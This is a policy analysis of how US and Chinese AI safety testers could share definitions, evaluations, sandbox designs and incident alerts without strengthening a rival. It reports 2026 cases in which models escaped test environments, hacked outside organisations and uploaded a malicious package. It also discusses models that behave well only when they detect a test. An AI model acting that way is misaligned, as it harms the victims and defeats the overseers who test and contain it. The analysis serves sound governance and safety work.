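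Britain invited China to the Bletchley summit in 2023, and the countries that attended commissioned a regular scientific review of AI risks. For the latest edition, 29 nations, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a member of the advisory panel, and more than 100 experts contributed (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*). The experts had full discretion over the content. Staff from the British institute and from Mila, Bengio's institute in Quebec, run the secretariat.

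The review gives specialists in both countries a common set of evidence. Xiao Qian of CISS, for example, cites it in her essay for Xiao and colleagues when she argues that China and the United States should give particular attention to AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological risks. But the review's contributors depend heavily on what others publish, so the pause in CAISI's published evaluations may leave the next edition with less evidence from the American government.

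Singapore goes further in bringing specialists from the two countries together. In May 2026 its government held a two-day scientific exchange, which led to a list of research priorities in July. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT took part, as did members of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI is listed. The steering committee included Xue Lan, Yao, Zhang and the Shanghai laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, as well as Meserole, who now runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

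The resulting document is more technical than the scientists' declarations. Its priorities include harder tests of cyber skills, studies of how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it, and evaluations that still work when a model detects that it is being tested. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, including giving an agent only the permissions it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

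All the contributors took part in a personal capacity, and they agreed on research priorities but made no commitment to joint research. Still, this route comes closest to a working technical channel, because people who build and test models in both countries helped produce the same document. An official link could turn one of the document's priorities into a shared project. For example, CAISI and the Shanghai laboratory might each run an agreed test of whether models recognise evaluations, and then compare results.

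Intermediaries can also prevent duplicated effort. The Shanghai laboratory runs its tests with British software, and the British institute works with CAISI in the network, so the institute's staff could explain to each side how the other had set up a published evaluation. They would need American consent to share an unpublished American finding. CISS has another European contact, the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, with which it held four rounds of talks on AI and security in 2024 and 2025, according to CISS's *China–Europe Track II Dialogue on the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

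### China's new organisation

China remains outside the institute network but has begun to build an international body of its own. Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement on 16 July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), headquartered in Shanghai. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University (2026).

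The United States has not joined WAICO and is unlikely to do so soon, because it opposes global governance of AI. WAICO is also an organisation of governments with a broad purpose. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). It has not yet produced any known technical work on safety.

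A smaller Chinese initiative may have more effect on testing. In Geneva that July, CAICT invited organisations around the world to pool their benchmarks and evaluation capabilities. If many accept, one group of countries could rely on tests that CAICT helped design, while another follows the institute network's guidance. A company might then pass a safety test in one group and fail it in the other because the two score it differently. Singapore's meetings reduce this risk a little because CAICT and several of the network's institutes attend, but a direct link between American and Chinese testers would reduce it more.

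### Papers with authors in both countries

Scientists also exchange methods by writing papers together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) counts the foreign co-authors of American researchers on AI safety papers. China overtook Britain as the most common partner country in 2017 and kept that position through 2022, the last full year of data. In AI research as a whole, American and Chinese scientists work together more than scientists from any other two countries.

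The ranking makes the collaboration sound larger than it is, because a large majority of American safety papers in the data had no foreign co-author. China leads only among the rest. Bucknall and colleagues left out 2023 and 2024 because the data were incomplete, so the count ends before most governments had founded safety institutes and cannot show whether later political tension reduced the number of joint papers.

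Co-authors share more than conference speakers do. They may work on the same code, argue about why an experiment failed and agree on every number before publication. But they choose their subjects for scientific reasons, and a paper can take months to appear. Co-authors also rarely have access to a company's unreleased models or a government's classified tests. An official link could direct specialists to an urgent problem and, if both governments agreed, give them material that a university laboratory cannot obtain, but its staff would probably publish less freely.

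### Deniability and permission

Some participants believe private talks work better because governments are not responsible for them. R. David Edelman, a former American official who takes part in the Tsinghua and Brookings dialogue, told Brookings that governments have "total deniability" about what the experts conclude. Officials can adopt a useful proposal and ignore an embarrassing one. The digital economy group similarly called for leading laboratories and safety experts to discuss loss of control over AI in a dialogue that would not be "subject to bilateral pressures".

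There is a good case for relying on private talks between experts. A Chinese expert can admit in private that a safeguard failed without the admission becoming an American government finding about China. The private talks have also lasted longer than official ones. The Tsinghua and Brookings teams kept meeting under Trump, Biden and Trump again, while officials let 28 months pass between their meetings in Geneva and New York. An official link would bring authority, but whether it lasted would depend on the two presidents.

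Chinese institutions are less independent of their government than the word "private" suggests. DigiChina notes that all of CnAISDA's members are subject to state supervision, and a department of the Communist Party co-hosts the Track 1.5 dialogue. For the same reason, a laboratory director in Shanghai would probably want approval from higher authorities before giving an American agency unpublished results. Politics also affects private talks. Xiao Qian said in 2025 that new sanctions had made the dialogue with Brookings harder to continue. American participants face political risks too, since members of Congress scrutinise contacts with Chinese institutions.

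Both arguments can be right, because a government can approve a meeting and still disown its conclusions. Chinese experts have evidently been able to discuss definitions and scenarios with tacit approval, but they would probably need more than that to hand over test results, which may embarrass a Chinese company or reveal a weakness in its model.

Many participants in the private talks want official ones too. The digital economy group said unofficial talks are often "the only functioning venue for substantive exchange", but asked for a formal link to government talks in 2026. At Davos in January, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official dialogue to resume, according to the newsletter aisafetychina. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends that each government send senior officials and technical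 experts together.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, suggests that officials handle the more sensitive exchanges and unofficial groups handle the rest. He doesn't expect either side to believe the other's promises, but he thinks specialists can often tell from a conversation whether their counterparts have seriously studied a risk. The private talks already let professors and former officials make that judgement. A technical channel would let the people who test models for the two governments do the same, and it would work best if the private talks continued in case the official channel lapsed again.

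## What could be shared without strengthening a rival?

American and Chinese testers could exchange definitions, general test procedures and scores on public models without revealing much about how to build a stronger model. They would have to withhold techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, the expert knowledge behind weapons-related tests, and any unrepaired weaknesses. Most items worth exchanging contain both kinds of information, so safe sharing depends largely on whether specialists can separate the two.

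### How cooperation could go wrong

Bucknall and colleagues, whose paper also counts American and Chinese co-authors, mainly examine which kinds of safety research rivals could do together. They identify four risks:

- Joint work could advance the most capable models everywhere, including in ways that one country would have preferred to keep to itself.
- It could help the rival in particular to catch up or pull ahead.
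- It could expose secrets that have little to do with AI. For example, researchers who want to know how a model might attack a country's digital infrastructure need to know that infrastructure in detail.
- It could give a partner the chance to do harm, for instance by hiding a backdoor in software that the two sides build together.

Who benefits from an exchange depends on who already has the knowledge. If neither country knows a technique, both gain from discovering it together, and the gap between them may stay the same. Sharing a technique that American laboratories already use helps only the Chinese ones.

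The paper rates four areas of research against these risks.

| Research area | Advances models everywhere | Advances the rival's models | Exposes other secrets | Creates a chance to do harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
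| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols, meaning written procedures and best practices, are good candidates for sharing because they mostly record what both sides already know. The main danger is that a country will steer a standard towards its own companies' interests.

Verification means checking a claim someone has already made. An evaluator might try to find out what data a developer used to train a model, whereas a verifier receives the model and a dataset and only has to confirm or refute that the developer trained the model on that dataset. The two sides can therefore agree beforehand on what the verifier will learn. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which member countries let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory. The sensors have a fixed resolution, and the observed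 country may inspect the aircraft before it takes off.

These ratings are the judgement of Bucknall and colleagues, who did not measure the risks or try to rate the benefits. Leaving out the benefits matters most for protocols, which may teach experienced testers little for the same reason that they are safe to share. The areas are also broad. Evaluations, for example, include tests for biased answers, which reveal no military secrets, and tests of cyberattack skills, which may. Casper and Mindermann cite the paper and include risk evaluations, certain verification mechanisms and risk-management standards among the areas where rivals can cooperate to mutual benefit. Bucknall and colleagues are more cautious about evaluations, but they don't advise against working on them.

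### Where the two countries' documents agree

Testers also need some agreement about what to test. For their 2025 paper *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues looked for it in 44 documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American. The documents include regulations, technical standards, company white papers and the reports that developers publish with new models. The researchers left out international declarations because they wanted to see what each country tells its domestic audience.

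They read the documents line by line in the original languages and labelled passages by the risk or policy discussed, using an adapted version of a catalogue from Georgetown University. This gave them 430 quotations. Two authors then independently graded the overlap on each subject and settled disagreements by discussion. They called the overlap strong if most or all of the material agreed, moderate if there was some agreement but also important differences, and weak if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

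| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing them |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity; lack of robustness; bias; systems that nobody can explain | Model evaluations; adversarial testing; outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarks |
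| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

The strongest agreement on risks was therefore about ordinary product quality. Agreement was only moderate on the subjects a technical channel would mostly cover, such as dangerous capabilities and how to test for them.

For chemical weapons, testing a model for forbidden content and testing how much it would help an attacker can give opposite results. CAICT's safety benchmark took the first approach, classing hazardous chemicals as forbidden content in the same group as gambling and pornography. President Biden's 2023 order on AI took the second, focusing on how much a model would add to what somebody could already do with the internet. A model that recites a paragraph from a chemistry textbook might fail a content test although it gives a would-be attacker almost no extra help.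 Another model might avoid every forbidden phrase and still guide someone through a dangerous project.

Siddiqui and colleagues relied on a narrow set of American material, with 161 of the 189 American quotations coming from the executive branch, many of them from Biden's now revoked order. They also did not formally measure whether different readers would label the same passages the same way. They collected the documents in April 2024. Since then, China has published its second governance framework and the Shanghai AI Laboratory has tested models for CBRN risks, so a new comparison would probably find more agreement on dangerous capabilities.

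The paper recommends that the two governments talk directly about dangerous capabilities and how to keep powerful models from non-state actors. It would leave reliability and other commercial safety questions to standards bodies.

### Definitions and test methods

Definitions and risk tiers are the easiest items to share. Each side would give the other a document explaining, for example, what it counts as loss of control and how it grades the severity of such an event, so that testers could understand each other's reports. Kyle Chan told Hass that common definitions of high-risk uses and guidelines on what models should refuse would also discourage "safety arbitrage", in which criminals look for the most permissive model in either country.

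Sharing a definition reveals very little about capability, but sharing an exact threshold can reveal more. If a government announced the score at which it considers a model a cyber threat, foreign specialists could work out which attacks it fears. The United States keeps its own cyber threshold classified. The two sides can easily share the names and descriptions of the tiers while keeping the threshold scores private.

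Evaluation methods are more useful to share, but it is harder to separate the parts that are safe to share from those that are not. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, would let the two sides discuss how to organise a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave, but not the prompts they use to extract sensitive data or specialist knowledge in fields such as biology. He also wants the US government to consult American developers about which details would expose their intellectual property.

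The most sensitive part of a test is elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can. Bucknall and colleagues cite an old finding that telling a language model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks. An evaluator needs such techniques to avoid underestimating a dangerous model, but any developer can use them to improve a product. A good test also lets someone who wants to build a dangerous capability measure their progress.

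Testers can describe how they choose tasks, count attempts and score answers without revealing their best techniques for eliciting a model's capabilities. But the recipient will then get lower scores than the sender on the same model, and may conclude that the model is safer than it is.

### Scores, hidden behaviour and sandboxes

The laboratories would exchange their scores on public models, and perhaps some of the models' answers, and each could try to reproduce the other's scores. This would show whether a test gives consistent results, and might reveal weaknesses that affect users in both countries.

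Sharing a newly discovered way around a model's safeguards could also help attackers. If the developer has released the model's weights, it cannot recall the copies, so the method may keep working for years. The laboratories could publish the failure rate and withhold the prompts that caused the failures. To reproduce the attack, they would need much tighter controls on who saw it.

Safety test results mean little if a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Testers could explain in general terms how they compare a model's behaviour in obviously artificial tasks and realistic ones. This would help each side judge whether to trust its own results, and it would add little directly to what a model can do.

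However, a careless or dishonest developer could misuse this knowledge by training a model until the warning signs disappeared, without changing what the model would do outside the test. If the test questions leaked into training data, future models might also recognise them. The two sides should therefore share the principle behind a test and let each laboratory write its own questions.

Secure test environments are perhaps the best candidate for sharing after definitions. Specialists could share design rules for sandboxes, such as which connections to cut and which actions to record, and explain flaws they have already fixed. Models from both countries acted outside their intended limits in 2026, so both sides could learn from the exchange. MacCarthy and Schonander include techniques for keeping models inside safe environments among the practices worth exchanging.

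A detailed plan of a working sandbox is riskier to share, because an attacker could use it to break in and a model might use it to get out. An account of an escape can also reveal how skilled the model was. But the laboratories can leave out the layout of any particular system, and much of the general advice would resemble ordinary computer security. They should be more careful about building the software together. To protect jointly built verification tools against backdoors, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and rewarding people who find hidden flaws. The same precautions would suit a sandbox.

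### Biological safeguards and incident data

A developer can reduce biological misuse by training its model to refuse certain requests, screening requests and answers with a classifier, or checking who its customers are. Testers could share how they combine these defences, how often a classifier misses a dangerous request, and how often it blocks a legitimate scientist. This information would help a company that has good engineers but no experts in biological weapons.

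A precise filter is hard to share safely because it requires a precise description of the danger. The examples used to train a classifier to recognise worrying requests could also teach a person what to ask, and someone who knows exactly what the filter blocks can try to keep requests just short of that. The two sides could share the filter's design and error rates and have each country's biologists write their own examples. But users who download a model's weights can leave out an external filter. Leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so they would benefit more from safeguards built into the model itself, which are harder to describe without discussing how they train the model.

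Incident data could include some of the same sensitive material. Chan proposes sharing examples of prompts and outputs, patterns of behaviour, the attackers' suspected aims and the kinds of people involved. If Chinese companies reported that a criminal group had disguised an attack as routine software testing, American companies could look for the same pattern.

A report could also identify victims, disclose an unrepaired flaw or show how a company detects misuse. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding in advance what a sharing system covers (such as incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities) and what it excludes. It also calls for enforceable rules on who may see the information and how they may use it. Companies can write such rules into a contract, but two rival governments have no court that both would trust to enforce them. The governments could wait until a flaw is repaired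 before describing it in full, although an urgent warning might have to go out sooner.

### Checking commitments

To verify a commitment, one side would let the other confirm a specific claim, for example that a training run used no more than a set amount of computing power. Researchers could develop methods for checking such claims together long before anyone used them on a secret system. Bucknall and colleagues mention a Cold War precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests, and this helped them make progress on arms control.

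Joint research on verification would reveal little if the researchers used public models and ordinary hardware. Inspecting a real data centre would reveal much more, because a visitor who came to count chips might also learn how the building is protected. There is also a risk that a country that helped design the verification equipment might build in a hidden way to fake its own compliance.

Some proposals would have the governments exchange sensitive facts as well as methods. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and how capable their internal models have become, as a basis for later verification. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would test such arrangements between the United States and China before extending them to more countries. These facts would help each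 government judge how close the other was to building a dangerous system, but they would also help it plan an attack or decide how hard to race.

Verification methods are also immature. Bucknall and colleagues describe hardware checks as at an early stage and consider mathematical proofs of safe behaviour inadequate for language models. The two governments have not agreed on any limits for commercial models, so there is little to verify yet. Joint research would still be useful, because a government may refuse to promise anything that neither side can check.

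| Item | What to hand over | Main lesson for safety | What to hold back | Can the two be separated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitions and risk tiers | Terms, categories, descriptions of severity | How to read the other side's reports | Classified thresholds | Yes |
| Evaluation methods | Task types, attempt counts, scoring rules, red-team organisation | How to test consistently | Elicitation techniques, specialist knowledge | Mostly, but scores may then be too low |
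| Results on public models | Scores and harmless sample answers | Whether a test can be reproduced | Working ways around safeguards | Yes |
| Behaviour that changes under testing | General ways to detect it | Whether good results are believable | Test questions | Mostly |
| Secure test environments | Design rules, repaired flaws | How to contain a model | Plans of working systems | Yes |
| Biological safeguards | General design, error rates | How to block misuse without blocking science | Dangerous examples, exact filter rules | Partly |
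| Incident data | Patterns of misuse, repaired failures | What to watch for | Victims, unrepaired flaws, detection methods | Partly, and less easily in an emergency |
| Verification of commitments | Research on public models and ordinary hardware | How to check a promise | Data-centre details, secret models | Yes for research, only partly for inspections |

### A joint test with invented numbers

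Suppose CAISI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory download the same open-weight model and give it the same 100 software-repair tasks. They agree on a protocol that allows one attempt at each task. CAISI reports that the model solved 62 tasks, but the Shanghai laboratory reports 41. All numbers in this example are invented.

The testers would first check simple explanations for the gap between their scores. They would compare digital fingerprints of their model files to make sure the files are identical, and check that neither laboratory compressed the model to save computing power. With 100 tasks and scores like these, chance could easily produce a gap of about 7 points but would be very unlikely to produce one of 21.

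Next they exchange the model's saved answers and grade them again. CAISI's grader accepts 48 of the Shanghai answers, where the Shanghai grader had accepted 41. The Shanghai grader accepts 55 of CAISI's answers, where CAISI's had accepted 62. Grading therefore accounts for 7 points of the gap, whichever set of answers is used. The testers read the disputed answers and find that the Shanghai grader rejected repairs that worked but also changed an unrelated part of the program. The protocol didn't say whether to accept such repairs.

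They settle on CAISI's grading rule, which leaves a gap of 14 points. The Shanghai laboratory reruns the tasks with CAISI's software tools and longer time limit, and the score rises to 58. It then copies CAISI's instructions to the model, and the score reaches 61. The remaining one-point gap could easily be due to chance.

| What the laboratories have made the same | CAISI | Shanghai | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
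| Model and tasks only | 62 | 41 | 21 |
| Grading rule as well | 62 | 48 | 14 |
| Tools and time limit as well | 62 | 58 | 4 |
| Prompts as well | 62 | 61 | 1 |

Tools and time seem to explain 10 points and prompts to explain 3, but the order of the changes could affect these figures. For example, better prompts might help only when the model has enough time to follow them. CAISI should also run the model with the Shanghai settings and see whether its score falls by similar amounts.

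Of everything the laboratories exchanged here, only the prompts could have done harm. If CAISI had written unusually effective ones, the Shanghai laboratory could have used them to improve other models as well. The laboratories could avoid this by writing a plain set of prompts together and keeping their best ones private. They would learn whether their tests agree, but not the full extent of what the model can do.

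Matching scores could also both be wrong. If the developer had included the tasks in the model's training data, the model would score too high in both laboratories. The laboratories would have to write new tasks from time to time, and agreeing on those would probably take more work than running them.

### Why CBRN is the hard case

Neither government wants a commercial AI model to help a terrorist group with a nuclear, biological or chemical weapon. Asia Society therefore suggests that CBRN risks could be the easiest early subject for technical exchange. It considers cyber risks more sensitive, because the United States accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing intellectual property. Both governments also use cyberattacks, so either could immediately use a better way of finding software flaws.

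But CBRN tests, such as the US National Nuclear Security Administration's (NNSA) classified assessments of Anthropic's models, contain some of the most dangerous information a government holds. An examiner has to know the correct answer to grade a model's answer about a weapon. A list of questions can reveal which steps specialists consider difficult, and even a grade can be sensitive. If a model suggests ten ways around a technical problem and the examiner reports that the seventh is right, anyone who sees the report learns which one works.

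The nuclear classifiers that the NNSA built with Anthropic show how testers can pass on part of what they learn. Other developers can learn through the Frontier Model Forum how to build and test similar classifiers without receiving everything the weapons specialists know. Nobody has announced plans to share the method with China.

China does not need American nuclear secrets to do similar work. It has its own weapons and experts, who could write the questions and grade the answers in private. The Americans could explain how a weapons agency and a company work together, how they protect the questions and how they measure false alarms. This could help because Asia Society sees no sign that Chinese testers can examine models under classified conditions. Each government might then tell the other that it had tested a model before release, though neither could check the result.

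Sharing safely is harder in biology because much of the relevant knowledge is in published research that scientists need for medicine, and no single agency can restrict it. A question that looks harmless alone may be worrying as part of a series. The two sides could exchange the general design of a test, such as one that compares how well volunteers plan a harmless laboratory task with and without a model, but they would have to leave out anything about how to make a dangerous organism.

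The best-known precedent for sharing a weapons safeguard dates from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, locks that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorisation. Bucknall and colleagues note that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing secrets about the weapons. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) summarises a study by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who found that more complex nuclear safeguards require closer cooperation and more trust, because each side risks exposing more.

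By that standard, the idea of a nuclear classifier would be easy to share, but help with building a good one would not. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) adds that earlier contact with the Soviet Union helped the Americans share the locks, while a lack of such contact hindered similar cooperation with China and Pakistan. This is a reason to start with easier subjects, so that the specialists already know each other if they ever need to discuss a harder one.

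### Selective sharing and safety in parallel

According to China Daily, Chan's similar proposal for "selective sharing" would let the governments start without negotiating a detailed list of what each side must disclose, then add to the arrangement "piecemeal" if it worked. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* also proposes starting small, with a working group that first exchanges information each side would lose little by sharing and then moves on to real technical cooperation.

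Chan suggests starting with public incidents, which would let the recipient compare the official account with what it already knows. If Chinese specialists described a well-known sandbox escape accurately and explained something the press had missed, the Americans would have some reason to take their next report seriously. But each side would still choose what to send. It could report only embarrassing failures that the other side had already discovered, or send so little that neither side learned anything.

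Sheehan makes a broader case for technical exchange, which he calls "AI safety in parallel". Each country would improve its own AI safety out of self-interest, whatever the other does, and the two would exchange some methods. He considers approaches to testing for dangerous new abilities, such as evading human control, among the most valuable things to share. He accepts that describing how to test for an ability can come close to explaining how to build it. If the details seem too risky to share, he would have the specialists discuss their general approach instead.

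Some of the most useful information might come to the United States from China. Sheehan thinks Chinese researchers may make breakthroughs in testing, and that Americans could learn from how Chinese regulators register and test models without copying their censorship. In China Daily, the policy analyst Daniel Castro likewise argues that the two countries can share research on detecting risks and responding to incidents without adopting common rules.

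Sheehan and Singer both reject trading safety measures for access to American chips. If China tested its models only to obtain chips, it might stop once it had them, and the chips would help it build stronger models.

### When safety makes a model more useful

A serious objection to all these exchanges is that work that makes an AI system safer can also make it more valuable, because people want systems that follow instructions and don't fail unexpectedly. RAND warns that safety technology is often dual-use, meaning it has both peaceful and military applications. A technique that stops a customer-service agent from obeying hidden instructions could also make a military planning system more dependable.

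Bucknall and colleagues cite reinforcement learning from human feedback as an example of a safety method that also improves a model's performance. Developers ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind that people prefer. If the United States had kept this method secret and later offered it to China as a safety measure, Chinese companies would also have received a better way to make products.

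Sheehan would compare a technique's effect on safety with its effect on capability. If it would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, he thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sensible, but nobody can yet measure safety and capability on a common scale. An average gain of 2 per cent across many tasks could also include a large gain in one dangerous skill.

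The benefit to a rival also depends on what it already knows. Researchers in both countries read the same papers, so an official exchange of published methods would add little. An unpublished technique deserves more caution, especially if American companies already use it and Chinese companies don't.

Before sharing an item, the specialists could ask whether a developer who cared nothing about safety would still want it. Such a developer would want a better elicitation technique but would have little use for a definition of loss of control. Sandbox designs are harder to judge, because a careless company might ignore them while an ambitious one might use them to experiment with models it would otherwise have considered too dangerous to run.

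## How would an incident alert work in practice?

An incident alert would be a short message telling the other government that an AI system has caused serious harm or may soon do so. It would reveal much less than an exchange of test methods, but officials would have to send it within hours, often before anyone understood the cause. The United States and China have agreed on a channel for such messages but have not said publicly what counts as an incident, who sends the warning or what the recipient should do. When Bessent described the plan in November, he gave no start date and did not explain how the governments would handle an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*.

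### The incidents of summer 2026

That summer, several models reached real computer systems outside their test environments. The channel did not exist yet, but these cases help show where a sensible threshold for an alert might be.

In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached records tied to individual patients, according to EconoTimes. A warning to Beijing would have achieved little, because nothing suggests that a Chinese system was in danger. Australia needed the warning, and a US-China channel would not have provided it.

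The July break-in at Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models is the best candidate for an alert, because developers from many countries, including China, publish their models there. If the escaped models had altered files on the site, they could have harmed users in the United States and China. American officials could have sent a notice suggesting that Chinese users check their downloads, without waiting for proof that files had been altered. But the first American proposal covered only threats to national security, and officials might have decided that a break-in at a private platform did not qualify.

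Anthropic later found that its models had compromised three other organisations in the same month, the German Marshall Fund reports. By 9 September the company had disclosed four such incidents. Its paper *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The affected organisations needed to know about the incidents, but China needed to know only if one of them was Chinese. In one incident, however, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Programmers anywhere might have installed it, so a technical notice to Chinese cyber defenders would have been reasonable.

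The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Here too, whether to send an alert would have depended on who the companies were and what services they ran. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also acted outside the scope of a safety test, but the German Marshall Fund names no outside victim. If the model reached no outside systems, Moonshot could have dealt with the problem itself.

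A rule requiring an alert for every escape would have produced several alerts from the United States and perhaps one from China. Chinese officials might have concluded that American laboratories were careless, and American officials might have concluded that China was hiding its failures.

An AI error in the spring of 2026 may have brought the two countries closer to a clash than any of these escapes. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026) retells a CNN report that intelligence analysts at US Special Operations Command used a chatbot to study a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapon parts to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and troops had assembled to board the ship before a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN had four sources, and the Pentagon declined to comment. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started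 a U.S.–China War*, complains that the technology world was too busy with imaginary catastrophes to pay attention to the incident.

American officials had little reason to tell Beijing about the boarding once they had cancelled it. If troops had boarded the ship, a quick admission of error could have been very valuable. The alert threshold would therefore have to cover bad advice that people act on, as well as models that act by themselves. Huxiu notes that the New York talks took place two days after CNN's story, and suggests that the episode led to the alert channel. The timing is weak evidence, because officials had been planning talks since July and neither government has linked the two events.

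### Threshold, sender and recipient

The governments could not report every case of a misbehaving model. The British organisation CLTR counted 306 incidents of AI acting out of control in July 2026, or about ten a day, according to Huxiu. Matt Sheehan hoped the talks would create a way to communicate about incidents "crossing borders or potentially crossing borders", China Daily reported. This criterion would exclude most cases, but it would still include minor ones, such as an agent sending unwanted emails abroad.

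A workable threshold could be that an AI system has done something its operator did not intend or cannot stop, and that the result either endangers essential services in the other country or could look like a deliberate attack. This would cover a harmless intrusion into a Chinese military network but not an expensive accident inside one American company. The governments would need a separate rule for criminals who deliberately misuse a model, which was Bessent's main worry in May.

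They would also have to agree on who decides whether an incident meets the threshold. Huxiu identifies this as the main open question and expects China to resist any arrangement in which one side defines a serious threat for both. A sender that decides alone can keep quiet about embarrassing cases, but giving the decision to the recipient would let it demand an explanation for anything. One compromise would let each government choose what to volunteer but require it to answer questions about events that have already affected the other.

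*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) compares AI risk to disease. The comparison suits an alert system because doctors report a suspicious group of cases before they know the cause. Officials who waited for a full explanation of an AI incident would usually send their warning too late.

As Bessent describes it, each government would report incidents involving its own models. This is simple when an American company runs its model on its own computers. But anyone can download and run Kimi K3, including someone in Texas, and Moonshot might not know. It would make more sense for the government of the country where the operator or its computers are located to report the incident. A victim may also notice the damage before the operator does, so governments should be able to use the channel to ask questions as well as send warnings.

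Both countries would need someone on duty at all hours to receive an alert, because Beijing is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter. According to Huxiu, China has not clearly assigned the line to anyone. Bessent and He could oversee the arrangement, but the duty desk would fit better in an organisation that handles computer emergencies, such as CISA in the United States or the national computer emergency response centre in China. Whoever runs the desk would also need permission to wake senior officials and to contact an AI company directly.

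### Writing and handling the message

The remaining choices concern the message and what each side may do with it. The table gives one possible rule for each choice. Neither government has announced any of these rules.

| Choice | Possible first rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Confirm a code by calling back on a number exchanged in advance | Somebody could forge an alert to start a crisis |
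| Minimum content | Time, affected systems, whether the AI system is still active, steps taken, and a technical contact | A vague warning gives defenders nothing to do |
| Deadline | First notice within two hours of the government learning of the event, and a fuller one within a day | Officials may wait until they have a flattering explanation |
| Duty to reply | Acknowledge within one hour, without having to accept the account | The sender cannot tell silence from hostility |
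| Confidentiality | Keep the message private, but allow warnings to people at risk | Publicity discourages honest reports, while secrecy can leave victims exposed |
| Later use | Do not treat the message itself as an admission of guilt | Lawyers may advise officials to say nothing |

The first notice should leave the cause open. An official who guesses that an agent malfunctioned and later has to withdraw the claim will look dishonest. It is safer to report that the agent is still active and that the government did not order its actions, if the official knows both claims are true.

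The deadline cannot run from the start of the incident, because even the developer may not notice it at first. Anthropic discovered its July intrusions only afterwards. Two hours is also far too slow for some military emergencies. Experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that if an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* includes proposals to put nuclear systems off limits, require human control over consequential cyberattacks, and set up a hotline. The first two matter more than the hotline when there is no time to make a call.

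Rules on how the recipient could later use an alert would be the hardest to negotiate. Chinese officials would not want their warning to appear in an American sanctions notice, but the United States could not promise to ignore a crime because China had reported it. A narrower promise would restrict use of the alert itself but leave investigators free to use evidence they found independently.

### What specialists can find out

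People who find a foreign agent in their network can often see what it did, but they may not know its instructions, which the operator has. If a company asked its agent to repair billing software and the agent entered a hospital's network while looking for the fault, the company's records should show the series of mistakes that led it there. If the instructions named the hospital, that would suggest an attack.

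Specialists could also rerun the job by giving the same model the same instructions in a sealed copy of the network and counting how often it strays. Suppose the operator claims that this happens in about 15 per cent of attempts. If that were true, the chance of 20 attempts without a failure would be 0.85²⁰, or about 4 per cent, so 20 clean runs would cast serious doubt on the explanation. Several failures would make it more believable, but an attacker could have chosen the model because it tends to stray. A failure that happens once in 10,000 jobs would probably not appear.

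The recipient can check whether an alert is credible by comparing its times and computer addresses with the victim's records. A hoaxer would struggle to get these details right. But a person controlling a deliberate attack would know them, so a match does not prove that the incident was an accident.

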